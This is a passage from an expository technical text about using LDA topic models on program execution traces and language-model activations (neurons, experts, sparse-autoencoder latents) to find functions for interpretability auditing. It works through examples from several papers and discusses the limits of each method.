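Wu took up the idea and applied it to execution traces. The procedure has seven steps:

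1. **Run the program.** Wu chose ten use cases for JHotDraw. Five of them draw a new figure, and the others move figures, delete them, bring them to the front, attach web addresses to them, or create and edit text. Variations on the ten use cases gave 47 scenarios.
2. **Record the method calls.** The scenarios produced 74,621 events.
3. **Filter.** Wu scored the methods and removed those that appear almost anywhere, which left 67,930 events.
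4. **Remove repetitions.** A method that ran many times in a trace counts once.
5. **Replace methods with words.** Wu looked up each remaining method in the source code and substituted the words found there, including those in its name, its parameters and its comments.
6. **Run LDA.** Wu used Gibbs sampling with 30 topics and listed the five most probable words in each.
7. **Label the topics.** Wu read each list of words and gave it a name.

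Removing repetitions keeps loops from dominating a trace, but it also discards the counts that LDA was designed to use. Wu describes every cell of the final table as 0 or 1, so a word that appears in hundreds of executed methods would get the same value as a word that appears in only one.

Once words replace methods, each topic is a distribution over the source code's vocabulary rather than over components, so Wu needs further tables to trace a topic back to the classes and methods behind it.

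Wu published 18 of the 30 topics with labels, including these:

| Label | Five most probable words |
|---|---|
| UNDO | undo, change, figure, activity, affect |
| DRAW RECTANGLE | shape, rectangle, draw, rectangular, figure |
| MOVE | drag, drop, source, listener, target |
| PERSISTENCE | store, read, write, input, output |
| ROTATION | radius, angle, reset, rotation, view |
| MAP | all, map, contain, object, vector |

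Most of these look like things a drawing program does, although MAP seems to be a way of storing data rather than something a user would ask for. Wu left the usual measures of correctness, precision (the share of reported features that are real) and recall (the share of real features that the method reports), to future work.

The published tables relate topics to classes and methods but not to use cases, so a reader cannot check, even roughly, whether the runs that drew rectangles had a high share of the DRAW RECTANGLE topic. None of the ten use cases involves undoing a step or rotating a figure, yet there is a topic for each. The drawing code may prepare an undo step whenever it runs, or the words may occur in code that ran for some other reason.

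Another table gives figures for four topics across eleven classes. Two of the topics have the same five words, "mouse event down tool added", but the class DragTracker scores 0.14 on one and 0.57 on the other. An auditor would have given both topics the same name and could not have told from the words how they differ.

The figures in that table are also hard to interpret. Wu presents them as a probability distribution, but the four figures for the class TextAreaFigure add up to 1.54, so they cannot be each topic's share of the class. The eleven figures for the first topic add up to 3.32, so they cannot be each class's share of the topic either.

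Duplicated topics may be a sign that 30 topics are too many. If each scenario gives one trace, there are fewer than two traces per topic. With 47 topics, LDA could give every trace its own topic and reproduce the table almost perfectly without finding anything the traces have in common. Thirty is less extreme, but it still leaves a lot of room for topics that describe only one or two runs.

### What the programmers' names contribute

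Wu's topics are readable because programmers wrote the words in them. The method depends on this, as did earlier work on source code. Baldi and colleagues say their method requires developers to choose reasonable names. Maskeri, Sarkar and Heafield (2008), in *Mining Business Topics in Source Code using Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, rely on the names programmers give to files, functions and data types. They still found no satisfactory way to generate labels automatically, because many of the words were abbreviations or acronyms, so they labelled the topics by hand.

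Topics are hard to interpret when the names in the code are unfamiliar. Baldi and colleagues could make little sense of the topics from CoffeeMud, an engine for text-based adventure games, because the word "mob" kept appearing in them. Several topics became clear once they learned that it stands for "mobile object", a computer-controlled character. The method can also miss a function that has no name in the code. Their topics did not include JHotDraw's use of the composite pattern, a standard way of treating a group of objects as a single object. They explain that any text-based method will miss a design pattern unless meaningful names reveal it.

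Names also affect which topics LDA finds. Suppose one trace contains a call to a method named drawEllipse and another contains a call to drawRectangle. If the two methods never run in the same trace, LDA has no direct evidence to connect them as method calls. After Wu's fifth step, both traces contain the word "draw". This could help, since the two methods probably do related work, but the connection comes from the programmer's choice of words and not from anything the program did.

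A comparison of the two JHotDraw studies suggests that the topics LDA finds in execution traces may depend largely on the names used in the code. Wu's MOVE and ITERATION topics each have the same five top words as a topic that Baldi and colleagues had found seven years earlier in the source code alone. Since LDA can find these two topics without traces, they are not evidence that traces reveal functions. The studies also differ on what the MOVE topic's top words, "drag drop source listener target", represent. Wu read them as moving a figure, while Baldi and colleagues read them as part of the graphical user interface.

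The neurons in a neural network have no such names. Each is identified only by its layer and its position within that layer, so an auditor who followed Wu's procedure would have nothing to substitute at the fifth step. The auditor could still run LDA on the neurons, but each topic would be a list of numbered units, and the auditor would have to find out what those units do in some other way.

### Failed runs and successful runs

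LDA can work directly on recorded events if the analyst has another source of information about them. In *Statistical Debugging Using Latent Topic Models*, Andrzejewski, Mulhern and colleagues (2007) knew which runs had failed and used this information to try to find the bugs responsible. A program may have several bugs, and nobody knows in advance which one caused which failure.

The documents are records from programs with monitoring code added. An event might be the program taking a particular branch or a function returning a negative number. To save time, the monitoring code records only a sample of the events, typically about one in a hundred. Each run then becomes a list of counts, as in ordinary LDA, plus a flag marking it as a success or a failure.

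Ordinary LDA does badly on this task because a bug accounts for few of the events in a trace. A program that crashes while printing, for example, has usually opened a file, read it and laid out the page first, and those steps produce far more events than the fault does. Andrzejewski and colleagues therefore developed Delta-LDA, a modified version with two kinds of topic, usage topics and bug topics. Failed runs can draw on both kinds, but successful runs can draw only on usage topics.

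The change is in α, the parameter that controls each trace's topic proportions. In ordinary LDA every trace has the same α. In Delta-LDA it depends on the outcome flag. With three usage topics and two bug topics, the values could be:

$$\alpha^{\text{success}}=(1,1,1,0,0)\qquad\qquad\alpha^{\text{failure}}=(1,1,1,1,1)$$

The Gibbs sampling rule is the same as before, except that its first factor becomes $n_{dk}+\alpha_k^{o_d}$, where $o_d$ is the outcome of run d. In a successful run, a bug topic starts with no occurrences and has an α of zero. The first factor is therefore zero, so the sampler never picks the topic and its count stays at zero.

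This small change has a large effect. Suppose ordinary LDA can fit one more topic. That topic could describe a bug that accounts for 1% of the events in failed runs, or it could divide a common usage pattern more finely. Dividing the usage pattern will often improve the overall fit more, because it slightly improves the description of many more events.

Delta-LDA uses only usage topics to describe successful runs. If these topics fit the successful runs well, they also describe most of what happens in failed runs, so describing it again with a bug topic improves the model's fit only slightly. The fit improves more when bug topics describe events that occur only, or much more often, in failed runs.

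Andrzejewski and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data. They generated 2,000 documents, half of them marked as failures, in which the "words" were the 25 pixels of a small square image. The eight usage topics were thick bars, and the three bug topics were small crosses. With the values of α they chose, each usage topic supplied on average 12% of a failed run, and each bug topic only 1.2%. Delta-LDA recovered all eleven topics quite cleanly. Ordinary LDA, run on the failures with the same number of topics, mixed the crosses with the bars or produced duplicate bars. Adding the successful runs did not help, because ordinary LDA could not use the information about which runs had succeeded.

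The data came from the procedure that the model assumes, as in the earlier tests of LDA on artificial data. Delta-LDA also received the true values of α. Ordinary LDA did not receive them in the main comparison, but a further experiment that supplied them gave similar results.

The idea of comparing runs with and without a feature predates Delta-LDA. Eisenbarth and colleagues describe a method by Wilde and Scully that runs a program on inputs that invoke a feature and on inputs that do not, then keeps only the components that ran in the first set and not in the second. This discards any component that ran even once without the feature. Delta-LDA uses counts, so a component that runs occasionally in successful runs and constantly in failed ones can still have a high probability in a bug topic. Delta-LDA can also separate several bugs at once.

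### Four programs with known bugs

The main test used four real programs: exif, which reads the information stored in photo files; grep, which searches text; gzip, which compresses files; and moss, which compares documents to detect copying. The bugs in exif had occurred naturally, those in grep and gzip were planted by hand, and moss had both kinds. Separate checking code recorded which bugs each run triggered, so the researchers had correct answers to compare with the method's results.

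| Program | Lines of code | Bugs | Successful runs | Failed runs | Usage topics | Bug topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exif | 10,611 | 2 | 352 | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| grep | 15,721 | 2 | 609 | 200 | 5 | 2 |
| gzip | 8,960 | 2 | 29 | 186 | 5 | 2 |
| moss | 35,223 | 8 | 1,727 | 1,228 | 14 | 8 |

The researchers set the number of bug topics equal to the number of known bugs. Someone investigating an unfamiliar program would have to guess the number.

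They assigned each failed run to the bug topic that made up the largest share of it, then compared the resulting groups with the true bugs using the Rand index. This index is the proportion of pairs of failed runs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both runs together or by keeping them apart. A perfect match scores 1.

They compared Delta-LDA with two specialised debugging methods. The method of Liblit and colleagues, from 2005, repeatedly picks the event that best predicts failure and sets aside the failures it explains, until none remain. The method of Zheng and colleagues, from 2006, estimates the complete event counts from the sampled ones, lets the runs vote on likely causes, and groups the results. The last column below is a calculation from the numbers of runs that triggered each bug, and gives the score for simply putting all the failures in one group. (It omits moss,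 where some failures do not belong to a single bug.)

| Program | Delta-LDA | Zheng and colleagues | Liblit and colleagues | All failures in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exif | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| grep | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| gzip | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| moss | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

Delta-LDA did much better than the other methods on grep and worse than them on gzip. Its gzip score is also less impressive than it looks, because one of the two bugs caused 174 of the 186 failures, and grouping all the failures together would have scored 0.88. The high scores on exif and grep are more meaningful because the failures were more evenly divided between bugs.

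Grouping the failures correctly is only part of the job, because a programmer also needs to know where to look in the code. The obvious approach is to list the most probable events in each bug topic, but some events are frequent in every topic. Andrzejewski and colleagues instead started from the event and calculated how strongly it points to one topic over all the others:

$$S_{kw}=\min_{j\neq k}\big[P(z=k\mid w)-P(z=j\mid w)\big]$$

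In the worked example with five traces, u is the most probable component in both topics, at 0.395. If the topics are equally common, an occurrence of u is equally likely to come from either, so its score is zero. The component a1 has a probability of 0.238 in topic 1 and 0.004 in topic 2, which gives it a score of about 0.97 for topic 1. To find what distinguishes a topic, an auditor would do better to use this score than the topic's probabilities.

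For exif, the two bug topics gave short, relevant lists of suspect events. The conference slides by Andrzejewski and colleagues show the top three events for one of the bugs. An expert judged the first two to be direct results of the bug and the third to be a "smoking gun" that immediately reveals the cause. Their probabilities were 0.99977, 0.695 and 0.567, so the two effects ranked above the event that exposed the cause. This is unsurprising because the model identifies events that accompany failure, and an effect of a bug can accompany failure more reliably than its cause.

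Results for the other programs were mixed. On moss, most bug topics corresponded to individual bugs, and Delta-LDA and the 2005 method each found at least one event that immediately revealed a bug's root cause and that the other missed. On grep and gzip, all three methods found events strongly associated with the bugs, but none immediately revealed a root cause. In some cases the monitoring code had not recorded any event that would have. Overall, the researchers judged Delta-LDA and the 2005 method about equally useful to a programmer, based on their own informal reading of the lists rather than a study with programmers.

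The usage topics for gzip provide some of the better evidence that topics can match functions. In one topic, the most probable event by far was in an inner loop of the code that finds repeated strings, and the runs with a large share of this topic were the slow ones that compress most thoroughly. Another topic consisted of code for handling commands and exiting. In runs with a relatively high share of it, gzip had done something other than compress, for example print a help message. The runs with the highest share of a third topic used an option for fast compression. The remaining two topics were less distinct.

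This is a better test than Wu's because it checks the topics against the commands that started each run, not only against the words in the topics. The researchers still had to read the source code next to each event to work out what the topics meant. Their task was also easier because gzip's users explicitly choose between fast and thorough compression.

### Choosing what to compare with

Other researchers have applied the same idea outside debugging. In *Contrastive Learning Using Spectral Methods*, Zou, Hsu and colleagues give the example of finding the themes specific to one author by comparing that author's writings with a background collection of news articles. They use statistics from the background to correct those from the collection of interest, and they report that a coarse model of the background is enough. This would be useful for a large AI system, whose ordinary behaviour may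 be too complicated to describe in full.

*Semantic Scan* (2016) detects new events in streams of text. It learns background topics from past documents and a second set of topics from recent ones, then refits the second set while holding the background topics fixed. The two sets can overlap a great deal at first, because recent documents contain plenty of ordinary material, but the refitting makes the new topics account for whatever the background topics describe badly.

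*Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) presents a version for non-negative matrix factorization. This version fits one set of topics to both collections but gives each collection its own table of topic weights. It favours topics that are active in the target collection and suppresses those active in the background. On simulated images with misleading background patterns, it recovered the target patterns where standard methods failed.

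All of these methods depend on the background. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025), a review of the field, says that a valid background should contain only structure that it shares with the collection of interest, and describes a statistical test for rejecting backgrounds that have additional structure. But a background can also lack irrelevant structure that the collection of interest has. If every failed run happened to involve a large file and no successful run did, Delta-LDA could fill a bug topic with the code that handles large files.

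For an AI auditor, getting the labels is the harder problem. Crashes are easy to recognise, and the researchers could detect other failures by comparing a program's output with that of a correct version. An auditor who already suspects a behaviour, such as favouring one country in political questions, could sort responses by whether they show it and look for topics specific to those that do. If nobody has noticed the behaviour, the auditor can't sort the responses this way and has to use ordinary LDA, which tends to find common patterns.

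## What counts as a word and a document when the trace comes from a neural network?

A program's method calls are already separate events that LDA can count, but a neural network computes tables of numbers, which an analyst must first turn into words and documents. The topics can change depending on which components the analyst records, when the analyst counts a component as active, and how much of the model's activity the analyst puts in one document.

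### Neurons, experts or latents

Neurons have no names, so an auditor can't follow Wu's procedure with them. Latents partly solve this problem, because software can describe each latent using the texts on which it is most active. A topic over latents is then a list of phrases that an auditor can read, although some of the descriptions will be wrong.

Experts are the easiest component to record, but each one contains many neurons, which may have different functions. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six models using nine groups of text that differed in subject, language or format. For each group, they picked out the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups and about 6% expected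 from random selection. The neurons specific to one group were concentrated in certain experts, but the models also used those experts for other groups. An analyst who records only experts would therefore lose some of these distinctions.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a similar conclusion using latents. For each expert in one layer of the model gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 latents that best predict when the router will choose it. They also sorted the latents' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single theme would have all 20 latents in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's latents fell into 11.3 clusters, so the experts are only somewhat coherent in theme.

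### When is a component active?

Suppose an analyst records three neurons while a model reads two prompts, P and Q, of four tokens each:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, neuron n1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| P, neuron n2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| P, neuron n3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.6 |
| Q, neuron n1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Q, neuron n2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
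| Q, neuron n3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0 |

The analyst then counts the tokens on which each neuron is active. The counts for n1, n2 and n3 depend on the rule:

| Rule for "active" | Document P | Document Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value above 0 | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Value above 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Largest value on the token | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the two prompts become the same document, so LDA cannot tell them apart. The most frequent word in both is n1, which is never strongly active. With a threshold of 1, the documents have no words in common.

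The last rule is top-k selection with k = 1, where k is the number of most active components kept on each token. It makes the documents identical again because it selects one neuron on every token and counts a highest value of 0.3 the same as one of 2.5.

Billings (2018), in *Categorical Mixture Models on VGGNet activations*, met this problem in a student project on a network that recognises objects in photographs. Billings ran LDA on about 16,000 restaurant photos, treating each unit in one of the network's later layers as a word. With a threshold of 0, even the top units in each topic had weights close to zero. Thresholds of 10 and 50 gave vague topics, and a threshold of 100 gave more distinct ones. At that setting, 99% of the photos in one of the four topics were labelled "food". A second topic was also mostly food, and Billings could not tell how the two differed without looking at the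 photos.

A single threshold for all components is also crude, because 1 may be a high value for one neuron and a low value for another. An analyst can instead give each component its own threshold, based on its usual range.

Even a value that is high for a particular neuron may have little effect on the rest of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the effect also depends on how much weight the router gives the neuron's expert and on how strongly the neuron feeds into the layer's output. Zhou and colleagues combine all three in a score for neuron i in expert e:

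$$I_i^e=\Big(\sum_t\big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token t, $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert, and $w_i^e$ is the vector that one unit of activation adds to the expert's output. The score reflects a neuron's influence better than activation alone does, but it measures only the size of what the neuron adds to its own layer, and that contribution may not affect later layers.

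### What the counts leave out

All three rules in the table discard the sign of an activation. On token 4 of prompt P, n3 is −1.6, one of the largest values in size, but none of the rules records it. Counting absolute values above 1 would record it as the same word as +1.6, even though the two push the layer's output in opposite directions. The usual kinds of latent avoid this problem because their values are never negative.

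The counts also discard activation strength, since activations of 2.5 and 1.8 each count as one occurrence. Counting a strong activation several times would raise the same problem as repeated calls from a loop.

Position and order disappear too. Document P records that n2 was active twice, but not that one of those times was on the last token, just before the model starts its answer.

Text also fits LDA better because each position in a document holds exactly one word. A single token can activate thousands of neurons at once but can't activate the same neuron twice, and LDA can't represent either fact.

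### How much goes into one document

Whether two components are co-active depends on the choice of document. In the example, n2 and n3 are never positive on the same token, so with a threshold of 0 and one document per token, they never occur together. With the same threshold and one document per prompt, they occur together in both documents, which makes LDA more likely to put them in the same topic.

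Short documents suit functions that a model completes within one token, such as choosing a word that can follow "an". Prompt-length documents can capture functions that extend over many tokens, but they also group anything related to the prompt's subject.

The analyst must also decide whether to include the model's answer in the document. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) gave pairs of related queries to the mixture-of-experts model Ling-mini. While the model read the prompts, it used nearly the same experts for both queries in each pair. Once it began to answer, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

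While reading, gpt-oss-20b activated almost identical experts in its later layers for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers. An auditor who recorded expert activity only on prompts could therefore overlook experts that matter a great deal to the model's answers.

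### Topics in a mouse's brain

In *Neural Topic Modelling*, Hathway and Goodman (2019) had to make the same decisions when they applied LDA to 367 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. The mouse was watching black and white squares appear on a grey screen. The researchers gave each neuron two possible words, one for a higher firing rate than usual and one for a lower rate. This preserves the direction of a change, and an analyst could do the same for neurons in a language model. Each document was a time window in which at least one square was on the screen.

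Hathway and Goodman ran LDA 100 times with different random starts, then grouped similar topics with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The clusters contained between 16 and 100 topics. They interpret a cluster of 100 as a topic that appeared in every run. By the same reasoning, a cluster of 16 is a topic that was missing from most runs, so an auditor who ran LDA only once would probably not have seen it.

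About a third of the clusters had a visual receptive field, meaning their words were especially likely or unlikely when a square appeared in one small part of the screen. In about a third of the clusters, the words came mainly from one 0.4 to 1 mm stretch of the recording electrode. The ends of these stretches closely matched the boundaries between brain regions.

The researchers did not give LDA the positions of the neurons or the squares, so these results are good evidence that topics over neurons can reflect real structure. The results do not show that the neurons in a topic work together, since two neurons can respond to the same part of the screen independently, and the researchers did not switch any neurons off.

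Several clusters had neither a receptive field nor a clear location. Hathway and Goodman suggest these may relate to something they did not check, such as the mouse's behaviour. An auditor would face the same uncertainty, since a topic with no obvious meaning could be noise or a function nobody thought to look for.

The choice of components also affected how finely LDA divided the material. When the researchers used only neurons from the visual cortex, the topics split one receptive field into several smaller parts that mostly did not overlap. Some of the new topics responded only to black squares, which no topic had done in the full analysis.

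### Topics over a language model's latents

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, ran LDA directly on activations from a language model. (Blei is one of the researchers.) Whereas Girrbach and Akata treat a sparse autoencoder as a topic model in its own right, Zheng and colleagues used one to produce the words and then applied ordinary LDA. The method has four steps:

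1. **Record the latents.** The researchers fed eight collections of text, including news articles, poems and summaries of US bills, through the model Gemma 2-9B. They recorded about 16,000 latents from one layer.
2. **Count strong activations.** A latent counts as a word on a token if its value exceeds its own 80th percentile, calculated from the values it takes when it is active at all.
3. **Filter.** They removed latents that are active very often or appear in more than 90% of the documents, and those whose descriptions concern programming, mathematics, grammar or formatting. About 8,750 remained.
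4. **Run LDA.** They fitted 50 or 100 topics, depending on the collection, and used the latents' descriptions to label them.

Zheng and colleagues wanted to describe the texts, and the topics did this well. They asked another language model to choose which of two sets of topics better captured a document. LDA on latents scored higher than LDA on words in 14 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was greatest for short comments and creative writing. A study with 68 people produced similar rankings of the methods.

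The filter is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to describe the model, because programming, mathematics and grammar are among the functions an auditor would hope to find. The researchers call the filtering crucial and report that their models do poorly without it, so an auditor who left it out could not expect equally good topics.

The topics may also describe the texts more than the model. For the bills and a collection of Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the topics over latents correlated at 0.5 or higher, across documents, with a topic from ordinary LDA on the words. An auditor could have found much the same themes without looking inside the model. For the poems and the short comments, nearly all the correlations were below 0.5, but some of these weakly correlated topics may describe tone or style, which are still properties of the text.

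Zheng and colleagues intervened on the model by combining the directions of a topic's latents into a single direction and adding it to the model's activations as it generated text. A judge saw an equal number of altered and unaltered texts and picked the one most relevant to the topic. Depending on the collection, the judge picked an altered text 84–99% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The combined direction can therefore change the subject of the model's writing, but this result does not show that the model normally uses those latents as a group.

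### The router's choices as a ready-made trace

A mixture-of-experts model needs no threshold, because the router either sends a token to an expert or does not. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, recorded these choices in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts. Treating each expert in each layer as a separate word gives a vocabulary of 1,024. The router picks eight experts per layer for each token, so one token produces 128 word occurrences.

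Avinash divides the number of times each expert was active by the total for its layer:

$$s_{\ell,e}=\frac{A_{\ell,e}}{\sum_{e'}A_{\ell,e'}}$$

Here $A_{\ell,e}$ is the number of tokens that the router sent to expert e in layer ℓ. The 1,024 results form the prompt's routing signature. An analyst using LDA would keep the counts $A_{\ell,e}$ and could run the standard algorithm on them directly. However, every document must have exactly one sixteenth of its occurrences in each layer, and LDA does not account for this constraint.

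The signatures separate broad tasks well. Avinash used 80 prompts, 20 each for coding, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and recorded the routing for the prompt and 32 tokens of the answer. The average similarity was 0.84 within a task and 0.62 between tasks, on a measure where identical signatures score 1. Simulated random routing, with the same amount of activity in each layer, had an average similarity between these two values. A simple classifier identified the task from the signature alone 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

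This is a small study of one model, and Avinash notes that it involved no intervention on the experts. The comparisons with random routing show that the router responds to something about the task. But coding prompts and story prompts use different words, and Avinash did not test how well a classifier could identify the task from the words alone. Four broad tasks are also much easier to distinguish than the narrower functions an auditor would look for.

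The differences between tasks were largest in the deeper layers, around layer 13. This seems to conflict with what Wang and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-20b, where unrelated texts used almost the same experts in deep layers. One likely reason is that Avinash's traces include part of each answer. The models also differ. OLMoE is an instruction-tuned model that does not write out its reasoning before answering, and Wang and colleagues found no comparable effect in a model of that kind.

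Wang and colleagues also explain why the router's choices are hard to interpret. The router computes its scores by multiplying the model's internal state by a fixed table of weights. Tokens with similar internal states therefore go to similar experts. But tokens with different internal states may also go to the same experts, so two matching traces could come from quite different computations.

### Assigning each neuron to one module

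An auditor has to turn to methods related to LDA for evidence on whether co-activation can reveal functions rather than themes in text. Yu and colleagues developed ULCMOD, which groups neurons and input samples at the same time. It avoids a threshold by averaging the absolute value of each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a sample, which keeps the strength of the activations but loses their sign and order. It then rescales each neuron's averages to show how unusual its activity is on each sample.

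The result is a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each sample. ULCMOD divides it into K modules, where module k has a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of samples $S_k$. It looks for the division F that maximises the product of two scores:

$$\xi(F)=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}\qquad\qquad B(F)=\frac{K}{\sum_k\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first score is the average activity of neurons on samples in their own module. Maximising it alone tends to give one huge module and many tiny ones, so the second score, B, is higher when the modules are closer in size. With 100 neurons, 100 samples and two modules, B is 2,500 if each module has 50 neurons and 50 samples, but only about 2 if one module has 99 of each and the other has one of each.

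Trying every possible division is impossible, so ULCMOD starts with a rough one, which can come from K-means, and improves it. It first holds the samples fixed and moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest total score. Then it holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the samples. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. Like Gibbs sampling, it updates one item at a time given all the others, but it always takes the best option instead of drawing one at random, so it can get stuck in a division that no single move improves.

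Yu and colleagues tested ULCMOD on three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 7,000 samples from seven categories such as coding, translation and ethics. They compared it with five standard clustering methods, but not with LDA. For ten modules in the largest model, ULCMOD scored 25.2 million on its own objective, and the best of the other methods scored 16.9 million. This is expected, because the other methods were designed to optimise different objectives.

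The classifier test is a fairer comparison. In the largest model, a logistic classifier given each module's average activity was about 2 to 7.5 percentage points more accurate with ULCMOD's modules than with the best rival's, depending on the number of modules. The gap was 2 points for ten modules, which could be partly chance with 1,400 test samples.

The balance score also strongly influences the modules. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons of the recorded kind, so ten modules with equal numbers of neurons and samples would give a B of about 37.1 million. The reported value is 35.9 million, so the modules are nearly equal in size. There is no reason to think a model's functions are all about the same size. If a hidden behaviour involved a few hundred neurons and appeared in 1% of the samples, ULCMOD would almost certainly merge it into a larger module.

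Yu and colleagues labeled each module by giving a language model the samples that most strongly activated it and asking what they had in common. Some of the labels, such as short direct queries or text in languages other than English, describe a kind of input but not what the neurons do with it.

ULCMOD assigns each neuron and each sample to just one module. This is a simplification, and Yu and colleagues suggest looking for a neuron's other roles afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, only 28–40% of the neurons they selected for a group of text were specific to that group, which suggests there may be many other roles to find. Subjects probably share fewer neurons than this figure implies, because some groups differed only in format, so a neuron used for mathematics in both formats would count as shared.

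Other methods allow a neuron to have several roles. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses independent component analysis, a technique from brain imaging, to find networks that can share neurons. LDA similarly allows a neuron to belong to several topics.

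## What happens when one component serves several functions?

A component can take part in several functions, just as a word can have several meanings. LDA handles this polysemy by assigning each occurrence to a topic according to the other components active in the trace. In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum propose that readers do something similar, inferring the gist of a passage and using it to work out which meaning of a word applies.

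Component s in the five-trace example serves both function A and function B. Take the typical assignment from that example, with α = β = 0.1, and let the sampler redraw one occurrence of s:

| Occurrence of s | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Probability of topic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In T1 | 9.1 × 2.1/24.6 = 0.777 | 0.1 × 3.1/25.6 = 0.012 | 98% |
| In T3 | 0.1 × 3.1/25.6 = 0.012 | 9.1 × 2.1/24.6 = 0.777 | 2% |
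| In T5, now in topic 1 | 4.1 × 2.1/24.6 = 0.350 | 5.1 × 3.1/25.6 = 0.618 | 36% |
| In T5, now in topic 2 | 5.1 × 3.1/25.6 = 0.618 | 4.1 × 2.1/24.6 = 0.350 | 64% |

In T1 and T3, the other components show which function s served. In T5 they don't, and the two figures differ from 50% only because the sampler removes each occurrence from the counts before redrawing its topic. One of T5's two calls to s may have served A and the other B, but the counts don't show which. A record that kept the order of events might show s running straight after a1, which would suggest that that call served A.

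A method that assigns each component to only one group, as ULCMOD does, has to put s in A's group, B's group or another one. If s is in A's group, an auditor who ablates that group will also damage B and may conclude that the group performs both functions.

### Merged, split and dependent functions

Allowing several topics per component is not enough to separate two functions that always run together. Suppose function A uses components a1 and a2, function B uses b1 and b2, and each of four traces contains all four components twice. A single topic that gives every component a probability of ¼ predicts these counts exactly. So does an even mixture of two topics, one with a1 and a2 at ½ each and the other with b1 and b2 at ½ each. Because both descriptions fit the counts equally well, their relative probability depends on the prior. With α = β = 0.1, the assignment that puts everything in one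 topic is more than 500 times as probable as the one that separates A from B, and adding more traces of the same kind increases this ratio. An auditor who wants to separate the functions needs runs in which only one of them is active.

The opposite error occurs when a system carries out one function with different components in different contexts. Suppose a model adds numbers with c1 and c2 in word problems, and with d1 and d2 in computer code. Because the two pairs never appear in the same trace, LDA will probably put them in separate topics. An auditor would label these topics "word problems" and "code" without noticing that both involve addition.

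Something like this happens in real models. Zhou and colleagues compared the most important neurons for the same kind of content in two formats, multiple-choice questions and free generation. On average across six models, the two formats shared only 35% of these neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 67% for multiple choice and 61% for generation. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. This result is harder to interpret because "apple" may mean something different in code and need different processing.

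LDA also has no way to represent a component whose effect depends on a particular partner. Suppose p makes a model refuse a request, and q cancels that effect when both are active:

| Active components | Model's response |
|---|---|
| p | Refuses |
| q | Answers |
| p and q | Answers |

With one topic for p and another for q, LDA describes the last trace as an even mixture of the two. An auditor who reads the topics as functions would expect some kind of partial refusal, but the model simply answers. A separate topic for the pair would describe the trace better, but it wouldn't fit the counts any better, because a topic with p and q at ½ each predicts the same counts as the mixture.

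This problem is milder within a single layer of a mixture-of-experts model, because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. But later layers process that sum nonlinearly, so an expert's effect on the final answer can still depend on the other experts chosen with it.

### More functions than components

Superposition is a network's use of the same components for more functions than it has components. It works because a function can correspond to a pattern of activity across several neurons, and there are many more usable patterns than neurons. Here are three functions that share two neurons:

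| Function | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 |
| G | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| H | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a function by multiplying the current activity by the function's pattern and adding up the products. When only F runs, this gives 1 for F and −0.5 for each of the others, so only F's result is positive. When F and G run together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the results for F and G are each about 0.5 instead of 1. This interference matters little if the functions seldom run at the same time.

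Whether LDA can separate the functions depends on how the analyst records neuron activity. If a neuron counts as active when its absolute value exceeds 0.4, G and H both produce the document "n1, n2", and no topic model can distinguish them. The scheme that Hathway and Goodman used on the mouse's neurons, with separate words for high and low activity, would produce a different document for each of the three functions.

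In *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, Lim and Lauw (2023) looked for several meanings in single neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. They listed the words that each neuron makes more or less likely, then searched the list for groups of ten words that tend to occur together in Wikipedia. In one example, they found groups about finance, visual appearance, places and sports.

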